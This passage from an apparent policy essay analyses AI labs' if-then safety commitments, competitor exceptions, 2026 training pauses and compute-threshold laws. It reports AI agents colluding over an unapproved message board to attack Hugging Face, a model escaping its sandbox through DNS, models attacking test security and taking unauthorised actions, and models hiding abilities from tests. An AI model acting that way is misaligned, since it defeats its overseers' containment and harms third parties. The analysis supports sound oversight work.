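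Westover's other main objection would hold even if the assessments were perfect. A safety case covers what the lab's own model might do once in use, but a rival may steal the methods and build a model without safeguards. Stopping only near the danger also leaves little time to negotiate with other countries, which have more reason to believe a company that has already slowed than one that promises to stop later. And a lab that has to justify each use of a model may use it less in public or on risky tests, so outsiders would know less about what AI can do.

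The disagreement is mostly about whether anyone can measure the risk well enough yet, and present evidence favors Westover. A 1% ceiling needs lab-by-lab risk estimates, which do not exist. METR's own assessments of the companies give no probability of catastrophe. Gan adds some support with a different argument. Among rules that hold compute shares constant, a regulator loses little by fixing the shares before knowing how well safety research works, provided that safety work does not also advance capabilities.

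One of Westover's lesser objections is that auditors might hold a company back for so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first. A cap can do the same, and a company cannot get released from it by passing a test. Westover proposes imposing the cap or a six-month wait as a stopgap while developing a science of risk assessment and seeking an international ban until people know how to build powerful AI safely. If the lead ran out before the science was ready and there was no agreement, the government would have to lift the cap without knowing whether the models were safe.

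## Company if-then commitments and their exceptions for rivals

A developer can tie its own pace to evidence of danger without waiting for a regulator. Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety policy built on if-then commitments. These policies suggest what a company will promise when its rivals may not do the same. The promises have become weaker. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor was less careful, and in 2026 Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause.

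### The parts of a commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The primer's main example is an AI model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. A commitment about such a model has four parts:

- The capability is the ability to coach a malicious amateur until they have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.
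- The evaluation is a set of tests of how close a model is to that ability.
- The safeguards are a way of offering the model to users in which even a determined one would reliably fail to get the advice, and storage from which terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal the model's weights (its trained parameters).
- The consequence is that a developer without these safeguards may not deploy the model or even store it, which probably means pausing development once there are warning signs.

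Nobody can run the ideal evaluation, which would give amateurs a laboratory and the model and count how many built a weapon. Testers can instead ask volunteers to do similar laboratory work with a harmless substitute. They can also have a human expert stand in for the model over chat, to learn which steps advice helps with most. Most developers use much cheaper tests, such as questions about chemistry and biology. A model that answers these worse than people without AI is unlikely to give good advice on building weapons, but a model that answers them well may or may not. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer by requiring the safeguards when tests suggest that the capability is near.

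This kind of promise appealed both to people who expected the capability soon and to people who doubted it would ever arrive. The first group would get safeguards soon, and the second expected the promise to require little more than testing. But each developer's promise covers only its own models. If a rival publishes the weights of an equally capable model, the amateur can still get advice from it.

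### Pausing together

One early answer to this problem was to make a dangerous result at one company stop the others too. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, proposes five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
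3. The other developers hear about the result and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the capability, and developers put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only once they reach certain safety thresholds.

The scheme has four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree in advance to pause under certain conditions, or hire a single auditor and all pause if any of their models failed. In the fourth version, a law could require both the tests and the pause.

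Because every developer in the scheme stops at the same time, the leader does not lose its lead when a test fails. But each developer has a reason not to look too hard for danger, since finding it would also stop its own work. A shared auditor or a law would help with this. The scheme's designers saw competition law as a particular obstacle.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy as requiring Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind,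 and reports that the company has dropped this requirement.

Version 3.0 replaced that promise on 24 February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, gives two lists of measures for each dangerous capability. The first list contains what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do. The second contains what the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

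The lists differ most for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work that AI searches for threats, and systematic tests of its models' alignment. Under the industry list, a developer should be able to argue strongly that its AI would not make any user or thief, even one backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, nor any of its own staff, including the chief executive. Anthropic could therefore complete its own list without being able to make that argument.

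Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. The total risk depends on many developers, so if a careful one paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen, so it withdrew the promise in anticipation of a conflict between pausing and competing.

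An appendix describes three situations in which Anthropic's promises depend on its competitors. It defines a "highly capable" model as one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

- Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead."
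- There is strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make such an argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
- A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

The appendix contains no promise for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the case that matters most for the follower problem. Anthropic added in April that it might also pause in other situations, and it writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so. Its first two promises are close to Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, in which a leader waits for its follower. But if a single careless company catches up, the first promise ends and the second cannot apply.

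Anthropic may also argue that its models add little to the risk that others already create, which it calls a marginal risk analysis. If this argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision. Anthropic must then publish how its safeguards compare with its competitors', the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation.

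### OpenAI's clause and Google DeepMind's alternative

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the associated risks before deploying a model that reaches a High capability threshold. For a model that reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI must also reduce the risks during development, whether or not it plans a release.

In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the April 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this exception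 at the time.

OpenAI began to rewrite the framework in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The new monitoring, one of the safeguards at this level, uses about 20% extra compute, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In September, OpenAI went further and argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

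Google DeepMind's 2024 framework gave the company another way to avoid a pause. If a model reached a test threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold, "or implement additional protocols," such as more precise tests. Karnofsky noted that the framework also let the company decide case by case which safeguards a given capability required. Google DeepMind has since revised the framework.

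The two rival clauses differ as follows:

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What relaxes the commitment | A competitor at a similar level without strong safeguards, or too little evidence about competitors | A competitor's release of a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the Trust must also approve if marginal risk plays a major part | The company, which a group of its own leaders advises on safeguards |
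| What the company must disclose | How it compares with competitors and why it is going ahead | That it is adjusting its requirements |
| Whether it still promises to stop alone | Only while it has a significant lead | Yes, unless it invokes the clause |

The most important difference is what happens when a company does not know what its competitors are doing. OpenAI may not relax any requirement until it confirms that a competitor has released a dangerous system. Anthropic promises to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so it is free to continue when it is unsure. Anthropic expects that it will often lack enough information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies, so better verification of what competitors are doing would make its promises apply more often.

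Open-weight models could more easily trigger OpenAI's clause. A developer some months behind OpenAI could do so by releasing a model with High capabilities and few safeguards. Because the best open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones, OpenAI might have to keep a safeguard for only a few months before the clause allowed it to reconsider.

### A promise nobody could keep, or an empty one

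Defenders of rival clauses think the clauses remove promises that companies would have broken anyway. A company that stopped for a year while two others raced would lose customers and staff, and its managers would face great pressure to reinterpret the policy. If the exception is explicit, the company at least has to say that it is using it. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk.

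Critics object that safeguards burden companies most when rivals are close, so an exception for rivals cancels the promise just when it would restrain a company. One participant in the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that Anthropic had presented the older policy as unconditional, and called the change to a conditional one "massive." The participant wrote that if Anthropic had always meant to act only if others did, it could have said so in the policy.

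The defenders' case is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. Once anyone can download a model that coaches amateurs in making weapons, a second such model adds little danger. But a company whose model might escape its control adds a separate chance of catastrophe, whatever others have released, so one lab in Gan's three-lab model could lower everyone's risk by slowing down alone. A marginal risk analysis that works for weapons advice should not be applied to AI research without a new argument.

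Rival clauses can also weaken each other. If every developer copied OpenAI's clause, one careless release would entitle all of them to loosen their safeguards at once. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards remain more protective would keep the others from dropping to the careless developer's level, but the least careful company would still be the baseline for everyone else.

Anthropic's policy had its first serious test in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company disclosed in an amended share prospectus on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current models. Under the 2024 and 2025 versions of the policy, dramatic acceleration of AI development called for specified safeguards, and Anthropic had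 committed not to train or deploy models without adequate ones. Under version 3.4, the same finding commits it to its own list of measures, and to a delay only if one of the scenarios in the appendix applies. Because OpenAI and Google DeepMind are also at the frontier, it would be hard to find clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. It postponed a training run later that month, but Amodei described such steps as voluntary, though the company hopes to formalise them. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. That promise makes no exception for rivals, but it also sets no test for when Anthropic would have to stop. So far the critics' reading fits the events better, because Anthropic's most serious trigger was met and the policy itself did not require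 a pause.

### Why triggers are hard to state

Anthropic has needed several attempts to define that trigger. One way to meet it is for models to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is for AI progress to reach double the speed expected without significant help from AI, and double the fastest speed Anthropic has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. In the second case, AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

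Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If the normal yearly gain is 3 times the compute and 3 times the efficiency of algorithms, effective compute grows 9-fold in a year. At double speed it grows

9 × 9 = 81-fold.

Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that the acceleration was below a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR had access to a private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In the example above, a factor of 1.97 gives about 76-fold growth and a factor of 2 gives 81-fold. No measurement of AI progress is accurate enough to tell these apart. In its *Review of the “Risks from automated R&D” section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from models in use on 15 July was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and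 Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

Also, by the time test scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind it is finished. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that it had previously identified an acceleration only after it had happened. Judging by expected progress avoids this delay, but outsiders then have to trust the company's forecasts, and Anthropic has kept some of these private because they could help competitors.

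Tests can also misjudge a model's abilities. Karnofsky warned that a model may look weak only because testers used poor prompts or gave it too few tools, or look strong because it has memorised similar problems. A model that recognises a test can hide an ability on purpose. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and may have stronger hidden abilities. A buffer between the test and the real danger corrects for poor testing, but it does not help against a model that deliberately scores low. By the time AI can automate AI research, it may also have done much of the work behind the risk assessment, and Anthropic wants analysts then to consider that AI may have manipulated key evidence.

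The companies also judge themselves. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The company was trying to attract investors when it made its November finding, though the finding shows that it does not always decide in its own favour. METR reviewed the August report with unusually good access, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review. METR could disclose only whether Anthropic had used that right and whether the redactions mattered to METR's findings.

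A company can also change the trigger. On 8 July, a week before the date that METR examined, Anthropic revised its definition so that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI was only making up for a slowdown in other sources of progress. The company had a reasonable argument, since the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, not a steady trend. But the revision narrowed the trigger when the company was close to it.

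### Thresholds from 2020

Some critics suggest that a careful person writing if-then commitments in 2020 would have listed AI that deceives people, or pretends to share its developers' goals, as a reason to stop. Models have since done these things, or come close enough that researchers disagree about whether they have. The critics conclude that companies should act as if they had made this commitment, and pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and developers have put them in place. In their view, doubt about whether a model has crossed the threshold doesn't justify continuing, because a threshold is meant to stop work when a system looks potentially dangerous.

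Anthropic's 2023 policy treated a model's ability to replicate itself and adapt without help as a threshold for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a checkpoint that leads only to more tests and faster preparation, because it no longer thought that the ability, at the level first considered, required those safeguards.

Defenders of later thresholds reply that people in 2020 were guessing, and that a pause at the first signs of deception would have come too early. Amodei's essay suggests the same of the 2023 letter. This is a good defense of moving the old thresholds, but it doesn't address the worry that developers will find equally good reasons to move the next one, since they have the most to gain from moving it and know the most about how close they are to it.

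### Conditions that cover everyone

OpenAI has since argued for limits that apply to several developers at once. Its post *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) proposes shared safety standards to limit how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each successive threshold before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the post. Like Anthropic in February, OpenAI argues that a lab holding back alone can lose ground. The first threshold would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not yet proposed where to set it or what evidence would be enough to pass it.

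EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is also working on a policy framework for the pace of development, separate from its safeguards for particular models, and plans to have it ready by 15 January 2027.

Researchers could also make conditional promises without their employers. Under a proposal that circulated on an AI safety forum in 2026, individual researchers would pledge to leave capability work for a set number of months, but only if enough of their peers across the frontier labs made the same pledge. Signers could take leave, walk out, or keep working but only on safety research. A website would publish how many people had signed at each company, without naming the companies. The proposal lists seven: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. It was inspired by biologists who agreed to stop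 work on mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules.

The pledge would remove the main danger in a stag hunt, which is being the only one to stop. Its trigger is also a number that anyone can read, whereas Anthropic has to judge whether every competitor's safety argument is strong. But signers would still have to keep their word when the trigger was reached, and a website that published only totals would make it hard to see who had broken the pledge.

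Researchers who signed might lose their jobs, and those in the United States on work visas would then have 60 days to find another sponsor. Chinese researchers might face consequences from their government. The organisers would also need a safe way to confirm that each signer worked at a frontier lab.

Followers are a problem for this plan too. One critic estimated that the labs they trusted less were two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long walkout would fail unless researchers at those labs joined it. A walkout also has less effect if progress depends more on compute than on people. As AI does more of the research, a company could continue without many of its researchers, so the pledge would be weakest late in development, when its supporters would most want to use it.

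## Slowdowns companies carried out in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each interrupted some of their frontier work for safety reasons. These cases are evidence of what a leading company will stop, and for how long, when its rivals have not promised to stop too.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

People usually trace these slowdowns to an incident in July, when OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with an evaluation called ExploitGym. The agents worked in sandboxes, test environments that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another. METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents made contact through an unapproved message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and shut it down. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue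 agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a safety group that OpenAI brought in afterwards, described the agents as seeking a high score rather than following a longer-term scheme. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, which suggests that its own tests had weaker controls.

### OpenAI's summer pause

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored limited code execution, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. Starting in late July, it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and some small experimental runs were still on hold in September.

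A second trigger came on 7 August, when OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company then paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and delayed the model's release for more testing.

Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI put safety and alignment work first in line to move to its more secure systems, so some safety research had probably stopped. In Gan's model, a pause frees compute for safety research, but in this case safety researchers may have had to wait for the same repairs as everyone else.

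METR and Redwood examined the break-in, but the evidence of what OpenAI paused comes mainly from the company itself. OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August, after the pause had ended, but kept its largest run on hold for another ten days. A few days before the announcement, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures made a slowdown unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

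In a test based on the break-in, OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI credits several long-running lines of alignment research for Astra's behaviour, so the result is weak evidence that the pause helped.

### The September pause

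In August OpenAI also introduced a rule for halting individual runs. Staff are supposed to pause a run if its monitoring raises a top-priority alert and they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 20 September, a research model working on an information-search task found a gap in its sandbox that let it send questions to a public chatbot through DNS, the service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use.

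The monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours, about two hours past the limit.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. ChatGPT and the service OpenAI sells to software developers kept running, the Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI abandoned the run that had escaped and planned a new one with more alignment training.

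According to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026), before resuming training OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and to carry out further simulated attacks on the system. These conditions are clearer than those for ending most of the other slowdowns, though OpenAI itself judged whether it had met them. It has since taken frontier training off the live internet and built a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

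The company's leaders later wrote that the pause had a real competitive cost, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026).

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during this pause, OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

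OpenAI relied on its own researchers and tests to make the decision, so outsiders could not easily judge how far short the model fell. The company was also under pressure, with AI executives due to meet President Trump the next day. Shelving the model cost less than halting research would have, because OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work.

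### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic also slowed down during the summer. At the start of September it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks because of two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. According to 北京商报, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs. It froze some of its reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training.

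If this pause began soon after the incidents came to light, it was already under way when Anthropic was saying it did not need to slow down. Outsiders did not learn of either company's summer pause until weeks after it had begun. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can lead its rival to stop because the rival sees it happen, so a pause that nobody can see would not have this effect.

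The two companies may still have influenced each other once the pauses were public. Nolan describes them as competing to look the most concerned about safety without slowing so much that customers leave. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them another reason to advertise caution.

Amodei announced three further steps on 30 November:

- Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model, the first long stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. It wanted the time to improve security and alignment.
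- It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research, as an experiment.
- It will not release new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve.

No incident prompted the training delay. Smaller-scale research continues, so the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay sets progress back by only days. Anthropic's embedded evaluators may be able to check whether it keeps to these steps.

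Together, the release hold and the 14-day wait could let Anthropic's researchers use a new model long before the public can, the reverse of the order that Lifland and colleagues propose. One advantage of holding back a release is that followers cannot query the model and train on its answers.

OpenAI published its own proposal for shared limits within hours, and pointed to its September pause as evidence of its restraint.

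### Which slowdowns followed a rule

| Slowdown | Trigger | Did a rule call for it in advance? | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pause | Hugging Face break-in | Disputed | Two weeks; longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI's limits on Astra | Possible Critical hacking ability | Yes | Under a month until release |
| OpenAI's September pause | Sandbox escape | Only for the run that escaped | 11 days |
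| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests | Unclear; OpenAI cited an internal standard | Replaced in November |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Incidents during tests | No | Several weeks |
| Anthropic's training delay | None | No | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Each new frontier model | Yes | 14 days per model |
| Anthropic's release hold | Inadequate misuse filters | No | Until the filters improve |

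The first row is disputed because safety experts thought OpenAI's policy may already have required a pause in July. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models...* (Nolan, 2026) reports their view that the models behind the break-in may have reached a category in which OpenAI was supposed to halt their development. OpenAI evidently disagreed, since in September it called Astra, which had played no part in the break-in, the first model it had placed in the Critical category.

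The Astra case is the best example of an if-then commitment working. OpenAI had published the threshold beforehand and acted when it could not rule out that the model had crossed it, which is the kind of buffer Karnofsky recommended. OpenAI also lost fairly little by waiting, since it released the model 27 days later, at first to selected organisations.

Most of the other stops came after something had gone wrong. Roon, a pseudonymous AI commentator, welcomed the summer pauses but asked the companies to slow down before an accident next time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the changes of pace a good first step but wanted verifiable pacing across the whole frontier instead of ad hoc decisions. The September pause supports his point, because OpenAI had a written rule for stopping a single run but decided on the wider halt separately, and a rival could not have predicted it.

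### What other developers released

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between its two pauses (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Anthropic had released Claude Haiku 5.5 by 7 October, six days after OpenAI's September pause ended (Simon Willison, 2026). Among Chinese developers, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October (The Next Web, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026), and Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, 2026).

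These dates provide little evidence about whether followers gained from the pauses. Developers spend months preparing a model, so most of the work on the models released in October was probably done before OpenAI paused in September. Nobody knows, either, when Moonshot or Alibaba would have released their models if OpenAI had not paused.

The pauses were also too short to have a visible effect on the lead. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 14 and 11 days. Suppose that OpenAI alone held the American lead of four to eight months, that all of its research stopped on those days, and that Chinese developers kept their old pace. The loss would then be

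25 days ÷ 122 to 243 days of lead = 10–20% of the lead.

The real loss was almost certainly smaller, because some of OpenAI's work continued and the American lead depends on whichever American company is ahead. Estimates of the lead are too rough to show a change of this size.

### Whether avoiding setbacks pays for a slower pace

Parrack argues that the United States might lose little or no speed overall by pacing AI development, and could even move faster, if doing so avoids setbacks like those at OpenAI. In Parrack's account, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. The company also had to notify more than 100 organisations that its agents had misbehaved.

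OpenAI's two pauses took up 25 of the 153 days from July to November, or 16%. If all its research had stopped on those days, a company working without interruption at 84% of full speed would have made the same progress. By this rough estimate, a modest slowdown could make up for the time it loses by preventing such pauses.

Under Gan's square-root formula, a company that cut its research share from 64% to 15% would at first work at about 48% of its former speed.

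These pauses left much of the research running. OpenAI carried on with smaller runs during the summer, and Anthropic is doing the same during its delay. This weakens Parrack's argument, because a setback that stops only part of the work delays a company less, so avoiding it also saves less time. It also weakens the safety case for the pauses, since capability research kept advancing during the time they were meant to provide. September is a partial exception, because OpenAI stopped its most capable models altogether for a time, which would have slowed any research that depended on them.

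A slower pace also has to prevent the setbacks. The September escape came after two weeks without reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models and several more weeks of security work, and it happened because the company had overlooked a network route. This suggests more time does not guarantee better containment. Parrack could answer that OpenAI never tried a steady pace, because it stopped after an accident, made repairs and restarted its largest run within six weeks of the break-in. Anthropic's delay is closer to what Parrack has in mind because the company chose it without waiting for another accident, but a single training run without an escape would not settle whether a slower pace prevents setbacks.

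## Compute thresholds, proposed laws and antitrust limits

OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for themselves when to stop in 2026, and neither could make a competitor stop. A government can bind every developer in its territory, but no government has yet used that power to slow frontier AI. Current laws require large developers to assess and report risks. One proposal in the US Congress would let a regulator limit the pace of development directly, though most of it would take effect only after 18 months.

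### Counting operations

The existing laws pick out the models they cover by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a company's chips perform to produce a model. Take 100,000 chips that could each do 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, and that reach 40% of that speed in practice:

100,000 × 10^15 × 40% × 86,400 seconds = 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day.

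This cluster passes 10^25 operations on the third day of training and 10^26 on the 29th. The company can therefore work out before training starts whether the law will apply.

| Law | Threshold | Applies from | What a developer above it must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | August 2025 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
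| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | January 2026 | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents; with revenue above $500 million, also publish a safety framework and follow it |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 | January 2026 | Assess and reduce risks, and monitor and respond to incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | January 2027 | Much the same as in California, with 72 hours to report an incident |

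Illinois passed a transparency law, SB 315, in 2026. Amodei, whose company supported all three state laws, explained in June why they stop at disclosure. He said that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have missed the real ones. Companies would publish their tests first, and lawmakers could write stricter rules once they had the evidence.

None of these laws requires a developer to slow down when it crosses the threshold. The European Commission comes closest to being able to force a slowdown, since it can restrict or recall a model that poses a serious risk. But this power applies to what a company offers in Europe, not to its research.

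California's law makes an if-then commitment to pause enforceable once a large developer includes it in its published framework, because breaking the framework carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The developer can still weaken the commitment, as Anthropic did in February, if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The penalty is also small for a frontier developer that wants to carry on.

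### Why a fixed threshold loses its grip

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose a leader trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the rate used earlier to illustrate Anthropic's trigger for AI research. A follower that copies from stronger models may need even less compute, and the last column assumes that copying halves the total.

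| Years after the leader | Operations for the same capability | With copying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 5.6 × 10^24 |

A follower that copies can match the leader's model while staying under California's threshold after one year and under Europe's after three, even though the leader's model exceeded both. If crossing 10^26 operations obliged a developer to slow down, the rule would therefore apply to the leader but not to the follower. Faster progress makes this worse. If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic research, efficiency would grow ninefold in a year, and even a follower that copied nothing would then need only 3.3 × 10^25 operations.

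As compute gets cheaper and training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are nowhere near the frontier. Raising it would exempt those models, but it would also exempt more developers who are catching up.

Legislators have tried to fix some weaknesses of compute thresholds. The European Commission can add a model below the threshold to the regulated group if its abilities warrant it. California requires its technology department to review the definitions every year from 2027. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in 2025, also covered models distilled from frontier models if the compute cost more than $5 million. That rule addresses copying directly, but a regulator has to prove that a developer distilled a frontier model, and a foreign developer has little reason to admit it.

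A threshold on training compute also leaves out the experiments that use most of a company's research compute, which a cap on research compute would cover. A threshold works better for choosing which models to test, as in Amodei's June proposal. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only for an unacceptable risk in one of those areas. A follower under the threshold would still not be tested.

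### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use for AI that day. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

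1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, in training and in use, and keep them from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

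The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that in December they accepted dates for parts of the plan. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold its first board review. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

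The Accord carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The Accord sets no limit on speed either. An auditor who found a company's controls failing would report to the board committee, which would have to make sure the company fixed them. Training could continue in the meantime. No company's pace depends on another's, and Gan expects no slowdown from the Accord.

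In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the Accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves questions open. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a start. The Accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

Two weeks before the signing, a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Common Cause argued that such promises were too weak. Its letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), said that voluntary commitments reach only as far as the companies allow. The Accord's audits may well catch careless work, but as a way to slow down rivals, the Accord has the weakness the coalition described.

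### Amodei's plan and principles

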